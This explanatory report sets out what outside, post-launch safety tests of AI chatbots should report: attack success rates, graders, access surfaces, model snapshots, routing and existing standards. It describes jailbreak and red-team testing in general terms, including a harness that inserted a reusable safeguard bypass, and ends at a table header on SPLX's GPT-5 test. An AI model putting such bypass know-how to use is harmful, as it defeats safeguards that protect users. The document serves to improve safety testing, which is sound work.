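# Minimum reporting standards for outside safety tests of AI models after launch

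## What an outside safety test is and what its report must settle

An outside safety test is a test of a released AI model by people who do not work for its developer and have no special access to the model. The testers send the model requests it ought to refuse, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud, and examine its responses. Journalists, security companies, campaign groups and university researchers run these tests, often within days of a launch. Many readers see the result only as a single number in a news story or blog post. How to interpret that number depends on facts that the tester knows and the reader may not. A minimum report is the smallest set of those facts that lets a reader judge what conclusions the result supports.

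### What outsiders can reach

Many leading commercial models run only on servers that the developer or its partners control, so an outside tester gets roughly the same access as a customer. This is usually black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as the ability to send a system inputs and analyse the outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two deeper grades. Grey-box access shows some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train it further on custom data. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model. Models with downloadable weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are the exception, since anyone with enough hardware can inspect their internals.

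The access surface is the route by which a tester reaches the model: the consumer app, the developer interface (API) through which programmers send requests from their own software, or downloaded weights. The route matters because it affects what comes between the tester and the model. A consumer app typically has a system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer places before the user's message. It also has safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and blocking systems around the model, separate from the refusals that the developer trained into the model itself. Through an API, the tester can often write the system prompt and change the sampling settings, which govern how the model generates an answer. These settings include temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and reasoning effort, which controls how much work the model does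 before it answers.

Charnock and colleagues consider the commercial product a poor place to measure dangerous capabilities. Guardrails can hide what the model could do without them, and rate limits can keep the tester from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result. Rate limits are a problem for almost any outside test, but whether guardrails are a problem depends on the question being tested. A tester who wants to know what the public can get out of a chatbot on launch day should leave the guardrails on, because the public faces them too.

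Outside testers can also lose their access partway through a test, which leaves them with an incomplete sample. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* noted in 2024 that the main developers' terms of service often prohibited this kind of research, and that a developer could suspend a researcher's account or even sue.

Testing that the developer arranges before launch is a different activity, even when the requests are the same. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes that company's terms. Invited assessors get early checkpoints (saved states of a model still in development) and are offered payment. Sometimes they also get versions with fewer safeguards or direct access to the model's written reasoning. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Government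 institutes in the US and the UK also test models before launch. These arrangements don't guarantee much time with a model. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Arranged testing has been changing quickly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) records that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding evaluators with "employee-like" privileges inside their labs. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they gave less access than OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. The main dispute has been over publication. In October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews,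 a fight over what gets made public* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Invited testers get more access than outsiders but must accept conditions on publication that outsiders don't face. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, treat three things as necessary for independent evaluation: freedom to judge and to communicate findings without undue influence, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough institutional continuity to keep going. Outside testers tend to have the freedom but struggle to repeat tests, since the developer can change or withdraw the model at any time. An invited tester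 can ask the developer which version was tested, but an outsider has to record whatever the product shows on the day, because that information may be impossible to reconstruct later.

### Six answers out of twenty

Suppose a company launches a chatbot, and two days later a tester sends it 20 harmful requests, once each. A second AI model reads the 20 answers and marks 6 as harmful. An editor runs the story with a headline that the chatbot "fails 30%" of the time.

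The second model is the grader, the usual word for whatever decides if an answer counts as a failure; a person or a simple rule can do the job too. Six divided by twenty is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader counts as having drawn out a prohibited answer. The division is correct. A reader who has only the headline still cannot tell:

- Which model answered. A product name may point to different versions over time, while a snapshot is one fixed, dated version. Kalkar and colleagues argue, about formal verification by licensed bodies, that a finding should attach to a specific version and setting and never to a product brand in the abstract. The same reasoning applies to a newspaper's test.
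- Whether the tester used the app or the API, and so which system prompt and safeguards were in place. The 14 refusals might be the model's own, or a filter might have produced all of them.
- What harness the tester used, meaning the software around the model during the test: prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. If the harness quietly tries again after a refusal, "once each" is no longer true.
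- What the sampling settings were.
- Where the 20 requests came from. The tester may have written 20 and sent 20, or tried 200 and kept the ones that worked.
- Whether the requests were harmful at all. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that a published set of "harmful" prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully.
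- What the grader counted as harmful, and how often it gets this wrong. A vague generality with a warning attached could earn the same mark as a working recipe.
- Whether the six answers contained anything that a search engine would not have turned up.
- Whether 30% is high. No other model took the test.
- Whether the developer has heard about the six answers, or has already fixed the problem.

The rate is a share of 20 requests that the tester picked because they were harmful, and most users never send anything like them. The phrase "of the time" is also misleading, because it suggests that three in ten ordinary conversations went wrong.

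Sending each request once also hides whether a chatbot gives in consistently to a few requests or occasionally to all of them. A chatbot that always gives in to the same six of twenty requests, and never to the other fourteen, scores 6 out of 20. A chatbot that gives in to each of the twenty about three times in ten also scores about 6 on average, so a single pass can't distinguish the two.

### Who needs the report, and for what

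Readers who interpret the result may be officials, purchasing managers or parents, and they will not rerun the test. They need to know what the tester claims, which version and product the claim covers, how many requests and attempts it is based on, how the tester chose the requests, and why they should trust the grader. It also helps to know what the tester sells, since a security company that reports a weak chatbot may also sell filters. These readers can probably do without the full text of the prompts if the report describes the categories and gives a few mild examples.

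The 30% is close to useless to the developer, who has to find and fix the flaw. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of the AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has occurred. To find it, engineers want the six prompts word for word, the six answers, the access surface, and the time of each request so that they can look it up in their logs and see whether a filter fired. They also want to know which of the two chatbots above they have built. Six requests that always work suggest six specific gaps, while twenty that each work occasionally suggest that the refusals are unreliable in general, which blocking six prompts would do little to fix.

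The developer needs this information early, and from someone who knows where to send it. Software security has an established practice for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and the public after time for a fix. AI has been slower to develop one. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, a former penetration tester, called his own process for AI vulnerabilities ad hoc. It was unclear, for example, whom to tell about a flaw in a model behind an API, since the flaw also affects every company that builds on that API. Coordinated flaw disclosure adapts the software practice to AI systems and also covers flaws that are not security holes, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice.

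A tester who wants to repeat the work needs the most information. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, writes in its report on third-party assessments that replication may require a near-identical model version and full documentation, from exact prompts to scoring rubrics. It acknowledges that this is often hard to achieve, and it has in mind assessors whom the developer is helping. An outsider needs the same things plus the harness and the sampling settings. The grader in the example is also a model that its maker may update, so the outsider needs its version and instructions too. Even with a complete record, the tester can't repeat the test if the developer has retired the snapshot, which is why Charnock and colleagues count continued access to a superseded model among the conditions for independent replication.

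A repeat test can also mislead if the first report gives only the total. Suppose a second tester sends the same 20 requests to the chatbot that gives in three times in ten. About six will succeed again, but on average fewer than two of them (0.3 × 6 = 1.8) will be among the original six. If the second tester knew only that the first result was "6 of 20", they would declare it confirmed. Someone with the original list would see mostly different failures, and might conclude that the developer had fixed the old ones and introduced new ones. Reporting the outcome of several attempts at each request would help testers distinguish chance variation from a real change.

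Published standards already ask for many of these items. A minimum report is awkward to design because its three users want different and sometimes incompatible things. For example, the developer needs the exact wording to close a gap, but publishing it would also give a malicious reader what they need to exploit that gap.

### What the tester is claiming

A test can support a claim that a failure is possible, that it happens at some rate, or that one model is worse than another. These claims need very different evidence.

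One good example is enough to show that a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of testing an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it does not try to measure anything. In the invented case, the tester needs one of the six answers, a competent person to confirm that it is harmful, and a record of how it was produced. Sample size hardly matters, and the tester can look for the weakest spot as long as nobody presents it as typical. But if the chatbot had refused all 20 requests, the tester would have shown only that those 20 attempts failed, and someone else might still succeed with a different one.

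A report that gives a rate must define what the rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues split the problem into three parts that a tester can write down: a criterion *s* for what counts as a harmful answer, a distribution *D* of harmful requests that the test is meant to represent, and a set of conditions *C*, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge. The quantity of interest, which they call α, is the probability that a request drawn from *D*, under conditions *C*, gets an answer that meets *s*. The attack success rate is only an estimate of α. The 20 requests stand in for *D* and the grader stands in for *s*, and either may be a poor stand-in. They would call "The grader marked 6 of these 20 answers" a descriptive statement, which is not open to dispute, while "The chatbot fails 30% of the time" is an inferential claim about requests that the tester never sent. With 20 requests,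 the confidence interval around that 30% is wide, and it doesn't correct for bias if the tester hand-picked the requests.

To support a comparison, each of the two rates must meet the requirements for a single rate, and both must measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug and 40% on the old one survive three years, that is some evidence for the new drug. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the survival rates would not be comparable, however many patients took part. They find that such mismatches are common in published attack success rates, for example where one figure counts success on a single try and the other counts any success in hundreds of tries. Even two properly matched rates do not settle which model is "safer". That is an evaluative claim, which also depends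 on whether a refusal rate on these requests is a good measure of safety.

Once a person has checked one of the answers, the invented test supports the claim that the chatbot can fail. It is weak evidence of how often the chatbot fails and no evidence of how it compares with other chatbots. The headline gives a failure rate, and readers will probably take it as a comparison too, since "fails 30%" suggests that a decent chatbot would fail less.

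If the tester states the claim outright, readers know which missing facts to worry about. This also protects the tester from having a finding played down. A tester who gets one usable set of weapon instructions in 300 attempts has found something serious and should tell the developer that day. But if the tester reports the finding as an attack success rate of 0.3%, the developer's press office could quote it as good news.

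## Existing reporting standards and the fields they share

Since April 2025, researchers, companies and government bodies have published at least eight proposals for what the report of an AI test should contain. None of the eight was written for journalists or security companies that test a chatbot's refusals in the week of its launch. But they list many of the same facts to report, and that overlap is a sensible starting point for deciding what a minimum report needs.

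### Eight proposals and their users

Developers often release a model report (also called a system card or model card) with a new model, describing the safety tests they ran. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for these reports, written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring method) about chemical and biological misuse. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test relates to, the construction and grading of the test, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the model's scores, a human or other baseline, and the conclusions. STREAM grades the description of a test, not the test itself, so a poor test described thoroughly could still do well. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues want the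 developer to show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published four months earlier, proposes what auditors should report, based on a survey of 25 works on AI evaluation. It focuses mostly on the circumstances of a test. In an audit card, auditors describe their expertise and background, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. The card also includes "obsolescence criteria", which are changes to the system that would make the finding out of date. These are useful for anyone testing a product that its developer can change without notice.

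*Eval Factsheets*, by Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta (2025), presents a form of 27 questions, some mandatory and some recommended, for people who create tests that others will use. The form records who made the test and why, what it measures, where its data came from, who or what judges the answers, and how far the test should be trusted. A factsheet for a published set of harmful prompts would therefore describe the set, but not what happened when somebody sent those prompts to a particular chatbot on a particular day.

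The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, and it covers setting objectives, running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a post on a French-language security blog, adds that the draft stresses documenting settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, and describes fixed limits on how much text a system may process. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version appears to have followed. The NIST centre behind the draft has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

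In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES), a group of nine governments and the European Union, built on the NIST draft in *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. Under the guide, evaluators should record the model version, the provider, the version of their own code, the prompt templates and all the settings, and keep complete logs from both the tested model and the grading model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a more general post by Canada's AI safety institute in the network's accompanying series, proposes five minimum items for any evaluator: the intent of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the caveats with a measure of statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest.

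OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) also addresses outside evaluators, mainly those who test the most advanced models. It is organised by the type of claim a test is meant to support, and lists the evidence to report for each type.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects results others have already published, puts them into a common format and shows readers which facts are missing. Evaluators do not have to fill in another form. The format is based on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Researchers can open a detailed view that lists each missing setting, while other readers see a plain sentence saying, for example, that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

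### The fields they share

The table compares the fields that six of the proposals name in their main texts. "Partly" means that a proposal asks for something close to the field, or asks for the field only in some tests. The table omits Eval Factsheets because they describe a test rather than a particular use of it. It also omits the NIST draft because the international network's guide builds on it, and including both would count some practices twice.

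| Field | STREAM | Audit Cards | OpenAI | Evaluation Cards | Canadian post | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose or claim | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model or system tested | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Prompts or tasks | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Attempts or budget | yes | partly | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Grading method | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes |
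| Limits of the result | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Settings for generating answers | partly | – | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Safeguards in place | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Statistical uncertainty | yes | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Tester's identity or interests | – | yes | – | yes | yes | – |

The first six fields appear in some form in every column, and the settings appear in five. So the common core consists of what the tester claims, which model they tested, what they asked it, how many times, with what settings, how they graded the answers, and where the result stops applying.

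The number of proposals that include a field is a poor guide to how much that field matters in a safeguard test. Two of the six proposals have no field for the safeguards in place, although readers need to know them to interpret any refusal. Only three have a field for who the tester is or what interests they have. STREAM has less need for one because model reports come from the developer, and readers already know what the developer sells. Readers of an outside test don't have the same knowledge of the tester.

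The six standards barely cover some facts that matter a great deal in outside tests. None appears to have a field for when the tester told the developer about a failure. The International Network's guide comes closest to covering whether the tester used the app or the API, because evaluators record the provider that served the model. It also comes closest to dealing with hand-picked prompts. Under its guidance, evaluators who adjust their prompts or settings as they go should do so on one set of questions and report results from a separate set they have not looked at while adjusting. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjusting and 20–30% for the reported result. The invented test in the previous section had 20 requests, so this split would leave four to six for the result, which is too few for a useful rate. The guide adds that the absolute size of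 each set matters more than the percentages. A small tester could at least report how many prompts they tried and dropped.

### Where safeguard tests fall between the standards

The International Network's guide expressly excludes "safeguard or red-team testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. The exclusion also covers automated refusal testing, which includes the invented test of 20 requests. The guide also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The network says it may address these areas in future publications.

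STREAM also leaves out red-teaming, and it is meant for developers describing their own tests. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly simple to extend to other subjects, such as cybersecurity, but that would still only add more benchmarks. The NIST draft is about measuring what models can do. Its introduction, as quoted in a comment from Princeton University, says that "many practices also apply" to other properties such as robustness, and NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for further types of evaluation. Staufer and colleagues include red-teaming among the procedures that an audit may involve, but they refer auditors to the literature on each procedure for technical details, and there is little literature on quick tests of safeguards.

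Testers cannot simply apply the guidance on capability tests to safeguard tests, because refusals play a different role in each. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model understands virology tries to avoid refusals because they hide the answer, and the International Network mentions adjusting prompts over successive runs to reduce them. A safeguard test, however, measures refusals. A journalist who followed the capability advice would keep rewording each request until the chatbot complied. That would be a legitimate test of what a persistent attacker can get, but it would no longer show what happens when somebody simply asks.

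Two of the proposals do cover safeguard tests. The Canadian post applies to every kind of evaluation, including tests of safeguards, and warns against publishing methods that would help attackers. It stays at the level of principle, though, and a tester would have to work out the individual fields. OpenAI's playbook is more specific. For a claim about safeguards, evaluators should report five things:

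- how they characterised the behaviour they were looking for
- which safeguards were in place
- their strategy for getting past them
- the harness they used to carry it out
- the budget or effort they allowed.

This is the nearest thing to a standard for outside safeguard tests, but it assumes a different kind of tester from those who test models in launch week. The playbook pairs these fields with the strongest credible attack that the relevant kind of adversary could make, and its example is a team of experts at the UK's AI Security Institute that built custom software for the purpose. Strong attacks suit the claim in OpenAI's table, that the safeguards are *sufficient*, because surviving weak attacks can't establish it. A launch-week tester usually claims that the safeguards failed in a particular case, and a clumsy attack that works is enough to show that. If anything, a clumsy success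 is more worrying, because more people could repeat it. OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, although its advice on attack strength would tend to make the tests harsher. It also warns that too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is, which is a good reason to report the budget whatever the result.

None of the eight standards directly addresses quick outside tests of safeguards. A tester can use the shared fields from the table and the safeguard fields from OpenAI, but still needs to add how they chose the prompts, which access surface they used and when they told the developer.

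### How much evaluators report now

Ghosh and colleagues ran their software on about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped the scores by model, benchmark and metric, such as GPT-5's accuracy on a set of maths problems called MATH-500. For each combination, they checked a short list of facts needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these are the temperature and the maximum answer length. Benchmarks where the model uses tools to work through a task need three more, covering the harness, the plan and the limits of the run.

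Of 50,461 combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of these facts. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The check was lenient because it did not cover the hardware or the random seed, a number that can make a random process repeatable.

They then compared developers with third parties on 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both had reported a score. On average, developers filled in 0.0% of the basic fields and third parties filled in 16.6%. Since there are two basic fields, 16.6% could mean that third parties gave both facts in about one entry in six, or only one of them in about one entry in three.

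Part of that gap may come from the way results reach the database. Some arrive through converters that read the output of testing software, while others come from leaderboards or direct contributions. Testing software can save the temperature automatically, but someone has to decide to include it in a table in a company's announcement. Ghosh and colleagues say that a field may be empty by choice or because nobody captured the information. The 0.0% is thus good evidence that the developers' entries lack these facts, but weaker evidence that developers are hiding them. The corpus consists of benchmark scores, so it doesn't measure how well journalists or security vendors report their tests.

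Unreported settings matter most when two reports disagree. Ghosh and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The comparison doesn't account for random variation, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Without the settings, a reader is unlikely to be able to tell which ones.

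Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined developers' reporting in more depth by using STREAM to assess the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two analysts scored the description independently, and the group then settled disagreements. They invited the companies to object before finalising the scores.

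Of the 23 criteria in the tally, eight were met in full by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing in full how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and saying what evidence would overturn the conclusion. Descriptions of individual tests met fewer criteria. The fullest description in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the fullest in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

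One of their cases shows how much a seemingly minor detail, the question format, can affect a comparison between models. In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of laboratory problem-solving in virology. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks the one correct answer from several options. When the test's makers later ran a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The o3 report stated which format OpenAI used, but not that the format might hide a difference between the models.

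All three model reports came out before STREAM, so the developers had not been asked to follow it. The three analysts also co-wrote STREAM, and they acknowledge that some of their scoring was subjective. They chose these reports for their unusual detail. Other companies had published less or nothing, which makes the gaps in these reports more significant.

Outside evaluators also need to document their independence. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers who selected and paid the evaluators. Only three reports scored above zero for integrity, one from Cohere and two from Google. Every report in the sample from an outside evaluator (METR, Apollo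 Research and the UK's institute) scored zero.

### The burden on small testers

A reporter who has one evening and only subscription access to a chatbot can't work through STREAM's 28 criteria and probably won't try. Ghosh and colleagues are themselves sceptical of checklists, which they say are mentally demanding and make teams repeat each other's work. They add that evaluators have not widely adopted this sort of documentation in the past. The International Network accepts that third-party evaluators may lack the resources to do everything, and says that which items they should prioritise is an open question.

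Much of the burden comes from reconstructing the facts afterwards. Writing down the model name, access surface, date and visible settings before the first prompt takes a couple of minutes. Testers who use an API can log prompts and answers as they go with software such as Inspect, one of the frameworks the network recommends. Those who test a consumer app have to rely on saved conversations and screenshots, which is more tedious but manageable for 20 prompts.

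Other items take work however early the tester starts. Repeating each prompt takes time and money, and so does having a person check the automatic grader. The best reply to the objection is to require these items only when the claim depends on them. The Canadian post similarly proposes disclosure in proportion to the impact and risk of the system under test. For outside testers, the claim is a better basis for deciding what to require, because a reporter and a national institute may test the same chatbot but make very different claims about it. OpenAI's playbook already varies the evidence by type of claim.

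If the tester with six harmful answers out of twenty claims only that the chatbot can fail, they need to report the model, the access surface, the date, the prompt and answer (redacted if necessary), any known settings, and who confirmed that the answer was harmful. If they want to print "30%", they must also report how they chose the prompts, the number of attempts, the grader's error rate and a range of uncertainty. The Canadian post shows that this range can matter even in a larger test, where a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89% and so may not differ meaningfully from a rival's 87. If the tester wants to call the chatbot worse than its competitors, they must show that every chatbot faced the same prompts, scoring and budget. A tester who doesn't have the resources for the longer report can still claim only that the chatbot can fail.

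Some of the burden remains, because the rule puts most of the work on stories with percentages and rankings, which editors like. But an unchecked percentage can mislead many readers, so it seems right for those stories to require the extra work.

### Gaming the template, and using it to dismiss findings

A tester can fill in every field truthfully and still mislead. Suppose a security company tries 200 prompts, keeps the 20 that work best, sends each once more and reports "20 prompts, one attempt each, default settings". Each statement is true, but readers can learn very little about the chatbot from the resulting failure rate. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, makes this criticism of Eval Factsheets, arguing that a form completed after the test can "wash" questionable practices and give a false sense of quality. Developers can mislead in the same way by selecting flattering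 results. The Canadian post also warns that overly rigid reporting approaches may encourage gaming.

Carro and colleagues propose pre-registration, in which evaluators register a written plan before they collect results and later explain any departures from it. Medicine and psychology use the method to discourage researchers from reporting only the results they like. Carro and colleagues had small and medium-sized teams particularly in mind, but a full protocol is a lot to ask in launch week. A simpler version would still catch the security company. Before the launch, the tester saves a dated file with the prompts and the scoring rule and gives it to someone outside the team, then reports every prompt in it. The tester can improvise afterwards as long as they report those results separately. This works only if the tester hasn't already selected the prompts by testing them on a very similar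 model, so they should also report where the prompts came from.

Developers could also use a reporting template to dismiss valid findings. If a tester reports that a model gave usable weapon instructions, the developer's press office could object that the report omits the sampling temperature. Often the tester could not have known it, because consumer apps tend not to show it. A standard that treats every empty field as a defect will count most heavily against outside testers, because they have the least access.

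An empty field should weaken only the claims that depend on it. An unknown temperature makes a failure rate harder to reproduce, but it does not make an answer the chatbot has already given less dangerous. Ghosh and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards along these lines. Incomplete records are still useful, readers can see what is missing, and the software gives no grades and sets no pass mark. A form for outside tests should go further and accept "the product did not show this" as a complete answer. A developer who considers the missing setting important can then supply it, since usually only the developer knows what it was.

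## Stating which model and which product was tested

Testers will probably write "The product did not show this" most often in the part of the report that identifies the model. They can copy a chatbot's name off the screen, but that name covers a model, its settings and the company's surrounding software. Any of these can change how many harmful requests get a harmful answer. Most forms for reporting AI flaws identify the system only by a model name. OpenAI counts the model, the reasoning setting, the tools, the harness and the safeguards as parts of the tested system. Outside testers should also report the model snapshot, the system prompt and the state of the account they used.

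### The parts of the tested system

A family name such as GPT-5 covers several models. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared gpt-5-main with GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking with o3, an earlier reasoning model. An outsider who tests "GPT-5 against GPT-4o" may be testing either GPT-5 model, but only gpt-5-main would match OpenAI's comparison. Results can also differ by model size, as NBC News found with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Testers using an app should copy the full model name from its menu. Those using an API should save the model identifier from the request and, if the API returns one, from the response.

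A model identifier doesn't always specify a fixed snapshot. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) matched seven consumer systems to the closest API models they could find. The identifier gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 ends in a date, while gpt-5.3-chat-latest is an alias, which the developer can point to a newer version. The identifier claude-sonnet-4-6 has neither a date nor "latest", so readers can't tell from the name alone whether the model behind it can change. Testers who want others to repeat their work should use a dated identifier if there is one, and save the developer's documentation page on the day of the test. If an app doesn't show a snapshot, testers should record "snapshot not shown" and the date.

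The same identifier can also cover different reasoning modes. Wang and colleagues matched both the "Fast" and the "Thinking" versions of Gemini 3 Flash to one API model, with its thinking level set to low or high. A model that reasons for longer may notice a disguised request that it would otherwise have answered, or produce a more complete harmful answer. OpenAI left reasoning on in most of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and labelled the exceptions "no thinking", which is enough detail for a reader. In an app with an automatic mode, the tester can write "automatic, level not shown".

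API testers write their own system prompt or leave it empty, so they should publish it or write "none". App testers usually can't see the developer's prompt, so they can write "developer's own, not shown" and report any custom instructions they added. Wang and colleagues warn that the circulated texts believed to be the main chatbots' hidden prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so testers shouldn't present one as the live prompt.

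Tools such as web search affect what a test measures. If a chatbot finds dangerous instructions on a web page and repeats them, the failure is real, but it may be weak evidence of what the model knows. Wang and colleagues turned off every tool in ChatGPT and Claude. They couldn't turn off search in Gemini, so they began each prompt with an instruction not to search. A tester who adds such an instruction should report it, because it changes the prompt. A tester who wants to know what the public gets should leave the tools as they are and note which answers show a search.

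Testers usually control the harness, so they have little excuse for not describing it. For example, according to OpenAI, the custom software that the UK's AI Security Institute used against GPT-5.5 inserted a reusable bypass into the conversation and preserved it from turn to turn. A reader who assumed the prompts were typed in by hand would misjudge who could repeat the result. For a small test, "pasted by hand, new chat each time, no retries" is enough. API testers should also name any intermediary. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University study of four chatbots, used OpenRouter, a broker that may send a request to the developer's servers or to another company's.

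Safeguards are the hardest part for an outsider to see. Only 5% of the attacks by Steel and colleagues succeeded against Meta AI, but a filter had blocked the conversation in 87% of runs, so the result is weak evidence of how the underlying model behaves. Testing through an API doesn't guarantee that there are no filters, and Steel and colleagues found a child-safety filter on Gemini's API. Testers can record visible signs of blocking, such as a notice in place of an answer or a reply that stops halfway. If they see none, they should write "no visible block", because a filter may still have acted without their seeing it.

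The test account can also affect whether a safety feature appears to work. In October 2026 Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reports that parents linked to newly created teen accounts got no alerts during conversations about suicide and self-harm that lasted up to an hour. Parents got alerts only when testers used much older accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Testers should therefore report the account's age, plan, country and stated user age, and whether memory was on.

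### Routing, fallback and silent updates

Many products choose a model for each request, which is called routing. They may also fall back to another model, for example when the user reaches a limit. Steel and colleagues had tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, but they found that ChatGPT's app mostly served them GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the larger GPT-5.5.

When a product routes requests to several models, its overall failure rate may not describe any of them. Suppose that in the invented test one model received 12 of the requests and refused them all, while a second received the other 8 and complied with 6. Their failure rates are 0% and 75%, but the published rate is 30%. The product as a whole did fail on 6 of 20 requests, but the next user's requests may be divided differently between the models.

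Which model answers can also depend on the request. OpenAI has described "auto-routing to safer models" as one of ChatGPT's protections, so a tester who uses a harmless question to identify the model may get a different model for the harmful requests. Checking the label after every answer and noting any message about limits is safer. Asking the chatbot what model it is doesn't help much, since it may repeat an outdated name from its training data. If the app shows no label, the tester can write "the app chose the model; not shown for each answer".

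Developers also change models without changing the name that users see. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. On difficult conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of answers that stayed within OpenAI's rules rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. On requests for self-harm instructions it rose from 80.5% to 89.0%, and on extremism it fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. OpenAI produced these scores itself, using automated graders on cases it chose to be hard, so they are not rates for ordinary use. Outside testers who used the default model in September and others who used it in mid-October would have tested different models under the same name. OpenAI published the scores on 27 October, more than three weeks after the change.

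Testers who look only at the overall score can also miss the effects of a model update. Google released a new Gemini Flash model while Steel and colleagues were working, so they repeated their API attacks. The overall success rate barely changed, from 58% to 62%, but successful attacks on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those on cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6, though both groups are small.

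The date and time of the test are therefore needed to identify the model. The same applies to any developer's figure that a tester uses for comparison. OpenAI notes in its system cards that scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from scores at launch. A recent card includes the update in the model's name, "GPT-5.5-Instant June Update".

Test dates can become the main point of dispute. OpenAI said in response to the ChatGPT for Teens report that much of the testing may have happened before parental controls were fully active. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the institute replied that it had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the features had fully launched. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* adds that testers ran roughly half of the 4,000 prompts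 before the launch and half after it. Separate, dated results for each half would let readers check how much OpenAI's objection matters.

### SPLX's three system prompts

On 8 August 2025, the day after GPT-5 came out, the security company SPLX published *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), a test of the model. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios with no system prompt, with a "basic" one and with a "hardened" one from its own product. It compared the results with GPT-4o's on the same tests.

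| System prompt | GPT-5 overall | GPT-4o overall | GPT-5 security | GPT-4o security |
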